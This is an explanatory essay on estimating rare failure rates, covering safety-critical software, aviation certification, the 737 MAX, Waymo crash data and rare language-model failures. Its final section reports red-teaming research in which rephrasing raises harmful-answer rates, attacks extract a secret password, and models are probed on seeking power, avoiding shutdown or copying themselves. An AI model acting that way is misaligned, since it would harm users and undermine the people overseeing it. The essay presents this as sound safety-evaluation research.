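| Failure probability if the program is faulty | Chance that the faulty program passes 10,000 demands | Chance of failure on the next demand |
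|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.9 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3.9 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.005 in a million |

The worst value of q is close to 1 in 10,000, because a program that failed once in a thousand demands would almost certainly have failed already, and one that failed once in a million would probably not fail next time. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most about 4 in a million. If the assessor had started with a uniform prior, treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she would have put that chance at about 1 in 10,000, 25 times as high.

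The prior helps over longer periods too. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer gave the program an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already had. With a credence of 0.5 that the program has no dangerous faults, the chance is at least 83%, and with a credence of 0.9 it is at least 97%. Over still longer periods, the minimum for a credence of 0.9 falls towards 90% but never below it.

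A prior can look more cautious than it is. Suppose the assessor keeps her credence of 0.9, but assumes that a faulty program is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1. This looks cautious because a faulty program would then fail on half of all demands on average. But nearly all such programs would fail within the first few tests, so after 10,000 clean demands the chance of failure on the next one is about one in a billion. She reaches this aviation-grade figure with a modest amount of testing only because her prior assumes that subtle faults are very unlikely.

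Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst-case prior changes with the evidence and with the claim she wants to make, so she can't use a single one for everything. They also note that small departures from independent trials can make a large difference to the result.

### What justifies the 0.9?

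One possible justification is the developer's record. Suppose we start with no idea how often a development method produces fault-free programs, and it has done so in all n previous projects. Littlewood and Strigini then put the chance that the next program is fault-free at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight fault-free programs in a row would justify a probability of 0.9.

But nobody can be sure that the eight earlier programs were fault-free, because some of their faults may not have shown up yet. Strigini and Povyakalo partly address this by assuming that successful past programs have a tiny failure probability instead of zero, and the worst-case calculation still works. It is harder to decide whether the new program is similar enough to the old ones, since nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

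Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that asking experts instead would help the assessor much. Experts on critical software get far less feedback than weather forecasters do, because they see few products and rarely learn how reliable those products were. Better records would help, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people were not collecting even basic data, such as how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

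Still, 0.9 is much easier to argue about than one in a billion. An assessor can compare it with the record of the developer's other programs and lower it if several turned out to have dangerous faults.

A small doubt about a safety claim can matter more than the figure in the claim, as with a proof that relies on a doubtful world model. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) describes an assessor who is 99% confident that a new aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight. If that claim is wrong, she thinks the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. Her upper bound on the risk for the next flight is therefore about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Accident-free flights lower the bound because they make the worst case less plausible.

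### Twenty-seven programs with the same job

If engineers can't show that one program is reliable enough, they could have three separate teams each write a version and let the programs vote. The system then gives a wrong answer only when at least two programs fail on the same input. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs, a rate that testing can still measure. If the failures are independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second would fail about once in 100 million hours. That falls short of the aviation target, but it is far more reliable than engineers could show by testing the whole system.

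In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether such failures are independent. Programmers working separately wrote 27 programs to do the same job, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the programs failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000. If their failures had been independent, two typical programs would have failed together on only about one input in two million. Joint failures were much more common than that, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Later experiments confirmed the result.

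Programmers can make similar mistakes without talking to each other, and some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in four million. But even if each program fails on its own random half of the hard inputs, both programs will fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 4,000, which is a thousand times the rate predicted by assuming independence.

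Using several programs still made systems more reliable in these experiments, but much less than independence would imply. The benefit is also hard to measure when the programs are already good. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail jointly once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the whole system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

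People can make the same mistake when they combine separate arguments for safety. Suppose a laboratory checks a language model in three ways, and each check has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the checks were independent, all three would miss only one such flaw in a thousand. But if 5% of dangerous flaws are undetectable by any of the checks, all three will miss at least one in twenty. A fourth check that relied on the same assumptions would hardly lower that rate, so the laboratory would do better to look for one that could find the flaws the others miss.

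### Certification without a measured failure rate

Western aviation regulators check that software developers followed a demanding process, set out in a standard called DO-178C, rather than asking manufacturers to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9. Developers and reviewers examine the requirements, design and code, and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) counts 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for the least critical level it lists. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. Its stated reason, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that the available methods do not give trustworthy results.

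Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators were requiring a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepting evidence that fell well short. Some people who cite their work conclude the opposite, that regulators are right not to ask for a failure rate nobody can measure. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that both sides are still making claims about how often certified systems will fail, so they need probabilities to settle the argument.

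Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, asks for statistical testing as well as evidence of good engineering, as Bishop and colleagues explain. This is feasible partly because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single program has to be as reliable as flight-control software.

Yet certification by process has coincided with a good safety record. In 1993 Butler and Finelli predicted that, without a major change in how engineers design and verify life-critical systems, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Bishop and colleagues report that aviation accident rates have fallen continuously over many decades. The prediction covered other industries too and allowed for better methods, so this decline does not quite refute it. Accident rates also reflect improvements in engines, training and air traffic control. But the decline would be unlikely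 if flight software certified in this way were generally dangerous.

Rushby and colleagues suggest an explanation. The development process makes it very likely that the software has no dangerous faults, and test flights show that any remaining fault is unlikely to cause a crash soon. A new type of aircraft enters service in small numbers, so regulators initially need confidence only in the first few months. If nothing goes wrong, those months give regulators evidence for confidence in the next few, when the fleet will be larger.

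Suppose an aircraft type has made 1,000 test flights without a failure and will make another 1,000 flights in its first six months of service. If the regulator starts out 99% confident that the software has no dangerous faults, the worst-case chance of six months without a failure is about 99.7%. If the manufacturer then doubles the fleet every six months, each half-year will contain about as many flights as all earlier flights combined. As long as no failures occur, the regulator can therefore be at least as confident about each half-year as about the first.

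This is still a hypothesis, and Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to check its numbers. It probably also helps that manufacturers tend to change designs gradually and that airlines have to report serious incidents, so engineers can fix some faults before they kill anyone. It is hard to tell from the accident record how much each of these contributes.

Even a very large fleet's flight record cannot show that its software meets the target. By 2014, Airbus A320-series aircraft had made more than 62 million flights. If software had caused no catastrophes on those flights, the rule of three would still give an upper bound on the catastrophe rate of only about one in 20 million flights. Confidence in a rate as low as 10^-9 depends on what engineers know about the software as well as on how long it has flown. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle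 Software* (2026) describes how researchers now apply similar reasoning to self-driving cars.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had installed software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

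MCAS met its specification, but the specification relied on false assumptions about sensors and pilots. The aircraft had two of the relevant sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single bad reading could activate it. Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise what was happening and switch off the motor moving the tail surface. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the false readings set off several other warnings at the same time.

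A proof that the program met its specification would not have revealed these mistakes. Test flights with working sensors would not have revealed them either, no matter how many there were, because MCAS was dangerous only when a sensor failed and the crew did not understand why the nose was dropping. The rule of three would have applied only if the trials had included broken sensors and surprised pilots about as often as real flights do.

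The assumption about pilots also weakened other safeguards. Because Boeing expected crews to step in quickly, it did not classify an unwanted activation as catastrophic, which made relying on one sensor look acceptable. The design and the safety assessment therefore shared a mistake, much as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs. Bishop and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as an example of how a thorough assessment can occasionally be badly wrong.

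The first crash should have greatly changed people's beliefs, because in Strigini and Povyakalo's method a single failure caused by the software reduces to zero the credence that the software has no dangerous faults. They say the normal response is to take the product out of service and fix it, unless someone can show that the software was not to blame or that the fault is tolerably rare. The US Federal Aviation Administration instead reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The agency's own analysis, which a congressional committee later made public, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash, which came less than five months after the first.

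## Driverless cars: a large record on public roads

Driverless cars have an easier safety target than flight software. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving, roughly 270 times the rate of catastrophic failure that regulators allow for an airliner's software.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers, who had a death rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra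 and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, a participant accepted this calculation but asked why the fleet should be so small. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

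Driverless fleets have grown a lot since 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and it now adds about 50 million every three months. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation requires a record with no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. If we count deaths regardless of fault, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

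The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city streets. A better one comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers. On comparable roads, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 such crashes in its first 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of also having none.

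At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, still few enough for luck to matter. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it thinks it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It has instead simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator and cover only crashes that human drivers caused.

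### Injury crashes

Injuries are common enough to count. In Waymo's data to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82% lower, and its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

The last figure is the least precise because it rests on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. By chance, the count could easily have been one or eight, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. For all injuries, there were about 183 crashes against an expected 1,024, and the interval is narrower, from 79% to 85%. These intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

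The improvement varies with the type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

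Waymo has done least well with rear-end crashes, probably because other people cause most of them. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes zero difference.

### Building the human benchmark

Nobody records every crash and every mile that humans drive, so Waymo has to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed. It starts with police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers hit each other, both have had a crash. Counting each crash once but dividing by every driver's mileage would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

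Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi company does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into a fine grid. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

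Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police, so it divides the reported human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction Waymo reports for these crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The true unreported share probably varies between cities. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so any unreported human crashes in those categories would make the comparison understate Waymo's reduction.

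These choices are another example of the reference-class problem, and they can change the human benchmark greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate a human rate of 1.27. Their estimate also covers Oakland and other surrounding places, and it does not correct for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives.

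Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than that of human drivers even when its crashes are counted more broadly. Across all their cities, Teoh and colleagues found 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, counting only those in police records. Waymo's rate was 0.67, or 55% lower, counting any injury that anyone alleged. The two figures cover different years and slightly different cities, but we can still be much more confident that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than we can be that the reduction is 82%.

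### Checking the company's sums

Waymo has a stake in these results. It has published its methods in peer-reviewed papers and lets anyone download the data, and federal regulators require it to report its crashes. But reviewers may not check every choice behind a method, so an outside analysis is stronger evidence.

Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They used this method instead of Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

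These judgements are subjective, but they are consistent with police involvement, which reports mentioned in 68% of the crashes that the researchers considered reportable and only 16% of the others. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to publish them. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers.

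*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the shares of different crash types, which requires no mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, they must make up a smaller share of the total. The findings agree in direction with Waymo's, but shares cannot show whether the total number of crashes has fallen.

The independent results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller difference in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, about as many as we would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

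Some critics object that the human benchmark is too low because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that it includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that answers the second objection fairly well. It found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for the latest generation of human-driven cars, and 92% fewer than for all cars. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not independent.

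There is no equally good answer about drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The record supports the belief that replacing the current mix of drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries, but it does not show that a sober, attentive person would be safer riding in one than driving.

Waymo's cars also often travel empty, with no one inside who could be hurt. Nearly half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo car. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

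### When the software changes

Waymo keeps changing its software, so no single version drove all 271 million miles. Miles driven by old versions count fully as evidence of a new version's safety only if the new version is at least as safe in the conditions it will meet. That is a substantial assumption, because an update that helps a car merge more smoothly might also make it slower to brake for a cyclist.

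Pooling the miles from all versions can hide a bad one. Suppose a new version has driven five million of the 271 million miles and has injury crashes at three times the usual rate. It would have had about ten injury crashes instead of the expected three or four, but the pooled rate would have risen by less than 4%.

An assessor could judge each version only by the miles it has driven itself. By the rule of three, a version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than the human benchmark. Waymo's fleet could drive that far in under four weeks if every car ran the new version. Showing the same for deaths would take at least sixteen months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version by then.

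She could also give the old miles partial credit. Suppose she is 95% confident that the new version has no more than 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and thinks that otherwise the rate could be ten times as high. The rate she should expect is then at most

0.95 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 6.7 ≈ 0.97

which is still about a quarter of the human benchmark. The 95% has to come from what the engineers changed, how they tested it and how earlier updates turned out. A hundred updates without a bad one would probably justify it better than another hundred million miles by a single version.

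Waymo replies that it checks every release against set criteria before using it, and that most of its miles are recent. It adds that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a technology, and even from different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating a technology's average effect, but a passenger tomorrow will rely on one version.

Waymo's published figures allow a rough check on recent versions of its software. Subtracting the totals through March 2026 (220.6 million miles) from the June figures leaves 50.7 million miles, with about 27 injury crashes and no additional serious crashes. The human benchmark implies about 161 injury crashes and eight serious ones over the same distance. Waymo may have revised some older figures between the two updates, and several versions may have shared those miles. But if the recent software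 had been as dangerous as human drivers, the crash counts would have been much higher.

The earlier peer-reviewed results have also held up. According to Waymo's summary of its 2025 study, injury crashes were reduced by 92% for those involving pedestrians and 96% for those at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles. After nearly five times that distance, the reductions are 93% and 96%. If updates had often made the cars much worse, the reductions should have shrunk.

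### New cities and new weather

The comparison covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, but Waymo was operating in 15 cities by September 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The rates in the five cities give some reason for confidence about the others, because Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Someone predicting the rate in another warm city with similar streets could reasonably start from Waymo's range and give more weight to local results as they came in.

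The record contains almost no evidence about how the cars handle snow, however many miles it covers, because none of the five cities gets an appreciable amount. A good record in Phoenix makes it more likely that Waymo's engineers are competent and would prepare for snow, but it provides no evidence about whether their sensors can find the edge of a snow-covered road. That evidence has to come from tests in snow, followed by a small fleet and then a larger one.

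The record also covers only Waymo. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to other companies, which publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### Freeway construction and a school zone

In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around construction sites. The Phoenix report found no crashes there connected with freeway construction. No one could have predicted the problem from Waymo's injury rates, because they exclude freeways and count only crashes. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues in Infobae that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

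The pause does not cast doubt on Waymo's record of few injury crashes on city streets, but the evidence never justified believing that the cars could drive safely on every kind of road. The pause should also slightly lower an assessor's confidence in Waymo's release process, which affects the 95% she gives to each new version, because Waymo put the cars on freeways before solving the problem. However, Waymo seems to have acted before the weakness hurt anyone in Phoenix.

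The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, has opened an inquiry into a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One such crash is compatible with an overall pedestrian injury rate 93% below the human benchmark, but Waymo's whole record may be too small to tell whether its cars are better or worse than human drivers near schools. If 1% of its miles were near schools while children were arriving or leaving, human drivers with an average injury rate would injure about one pedestrian over that distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Investigators can learn more from this one crash by working out when the sensors detected the child and how soon the car braked.

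## Anthropic's forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen often after release. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 queries and gets no bad answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 bad answers in 10 million uses.

But some of her 10,000 queries may have come much closer to a bad answer than others, and a count of failures doesn't measure how close each one came. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this closeness to forecast failures among far more queries than they had tested.

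### How close each query comes to failure

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one try and a dangerous answer on the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

Many requests that get a safe answer when tested once still have a small probability of eliciting a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When they generated one response to each request by always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

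The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a 10% chance of a bad answer, and every other query has a one in a million chance. In 10 million uses, the risky queries would produce about 100 bad answers and all the others about ten.

Repeated attempts can make a rare outcome likely. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the chance of at least one bad answer, as well as the highest elicitation probability and the share of queries above a threshold such as 50%.

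### A straight line through the ten riskiest queries

Elicitation probabilities can range from nearly one to less than one in a billion. To put them on a more convenient scale, Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, a probability of 50% gives a score of about 0.37, and 0.06% gives about −2.

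Jones and colleagues base their forecast on extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, after suitable rescaling. They assume that the highest scores follow the type called Gumbel. If so, once scores are high enough, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as that score rises. Each tenfold increase in rarity then raises the score by the same amount, so a graph of the score against the logarithm of the number of queries is close to a straight line.

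To make a forecast, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries:

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.6 | 1.4 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.8 | 11% |

The top two rows come from the test and the bottom two from extending the line. If the developer had sampled one answer to each of her 1,000 queries, she would almost certainly have seen no bad answers. Yet the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will get a bad answer about 11% of the time.

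Extreme value theory does not show that the Gumbel type is right. Jones and colleagues support it with an analogy to training. A language model's prediction error falls along a similar line as training continues, and picking the riskiest of more and more queries is a little like training for longer. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the main reason to believe it has to be that the forecasts work.

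### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated large pools of queries instead of waiting for real users. They used a small part of each pool as the test and a much larger part to represent deployment, or the model's use after release.

In some experiments on misuse, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

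Other experiments tested for misaligned actions. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before users ask it questions. The researchers combined these with two-option questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, and measured the probability that the model chose the bad option.

They compared their method with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors, converted into factors by which a forecast was too high or too low:

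| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad answer | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of queries above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

The straight line did better throughout, but its average error, a factor of 50, was still large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their misuse forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. Most of these errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the forecasts differed from the true probabilities by less than two percentage points on average. The forecasts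 were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check by sampling at least 100 full responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searching them for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the highest probability in deployment would be the same as in the test gave an error of about a factor of three. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the rise was correctly forecast three times out of four. The check covered deployments of at most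 10,000 queries.

The results on misaligned actions are harder to interpret, because a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do with real tools. The method also did little better than the baseline when the researchers averaged the model's answers over ten questions.

In the experiments, the deployments had up to about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Going from 10,000 test queries to 10 million uses is also a thousandfold increase, but it involves much rarer queries than any Jones and colleagues checked, and the line might not stay straight that far.

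### When the forecast fails

The forecast assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the tail of the distribution, where the riskiest queries are, keeps its shape.

In the invented example, the score rises by 0.6 each time the queries become ten times rarer. If the next two increases were 0.9 and 1.2 instead, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 40%, not 11%. If they were 0.4 and 0.2, it would be only 1.7%. The developer's ten highest test scores could be the same in all three cases.

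The tail can also change abruptly. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no such query, so the forecast would probably still be 11%. But about ten of the 100,000 queries in deployment would use the trick. This could happen even if the developer picked her test queries fairly from real use. If somebody discovers the trick after release and posts it online, the distribution of queries changes, and a larger test beforehand might not have helped.

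In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that such errors occur in practice. They used real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In a separate experiment, users tried to make a model reveal a secret password. When the researchers fitted the line only to the mildest kind of attack and used it to forecast the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

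Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of queries into a small set and a large one, forecast the worst cases in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60.

However, a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version of the training without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method avoids this by blocking the part of each training signal that would raise a query's risk, and it greatly reduced the risk of a leak. But Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and the training can prepare a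 model only for the kinds of queries the developer thought to include.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecasts also need accurate elicitation probabilities as inputs. If a query gets a bad answer once in a million tries, measuring that rate by sampling would take millions of answers to that query alone.

Angell and colleagues use a technique called importance sampling, which in their experiments needed ten to twenty times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model and correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a particular bad answer once in a million tries and the altered model gives it once in a hundred. The altered model gives the answer 10,000 times as often, so they count each appearance as 1/10,000 of a bad answer. In 1,000 samples they should see it about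 ten times, which adds up to 1/1,000 of a bad answer and gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the technique's estimate becomes very unstable and can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards partly written answers that look likely to turn out badly.

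Angell and colleagues also found that the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A test with only one wording of each request could therefore miss the riskiest queries.

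They used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries, and the forecasts were accurate. This test was easier than those of Jones and colleagues because the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set. The rephrased requests were also split at random, so different wordings of the same request would usually have appeared in both sets.

### Estimating from the inside

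Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, want to estimate the probability of a rare failure by analysing the network itself. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 1,000. In 10,000 samples, we would see each condition about ten times but probably never both together. If we assume the conditions are independent, we can still estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million.

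In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Such an argument treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are connected. If we later learn that the same word triggers both conditions, we have to raise the estimate, perhaps to one in 1,000.

Mathematicians reason in a similar way about Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. About one number in 14 near a million is prime, and there are 500,000 ways to write a million as the sum of two positive whole numbers. If the two numbers in each pair were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about 2,600 pairs. But when one number in a pair is odd, so is the other, which roughly doubles the estimate to 5,200. The true count is 5,402. The estimate keeps growing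 for larger even numbers, which is a good reason to expect no exceptions among them, though it is not a proof.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can write down general rules that separate good arguments of this kind from spurious ones.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only as much computing as 65,536 runs of the model.

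One method splits the model's internal state for each input into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to estimate the probability of very rare events. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that would produce the rare word. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the splitting method because a search is useless when nobody can find such an input.

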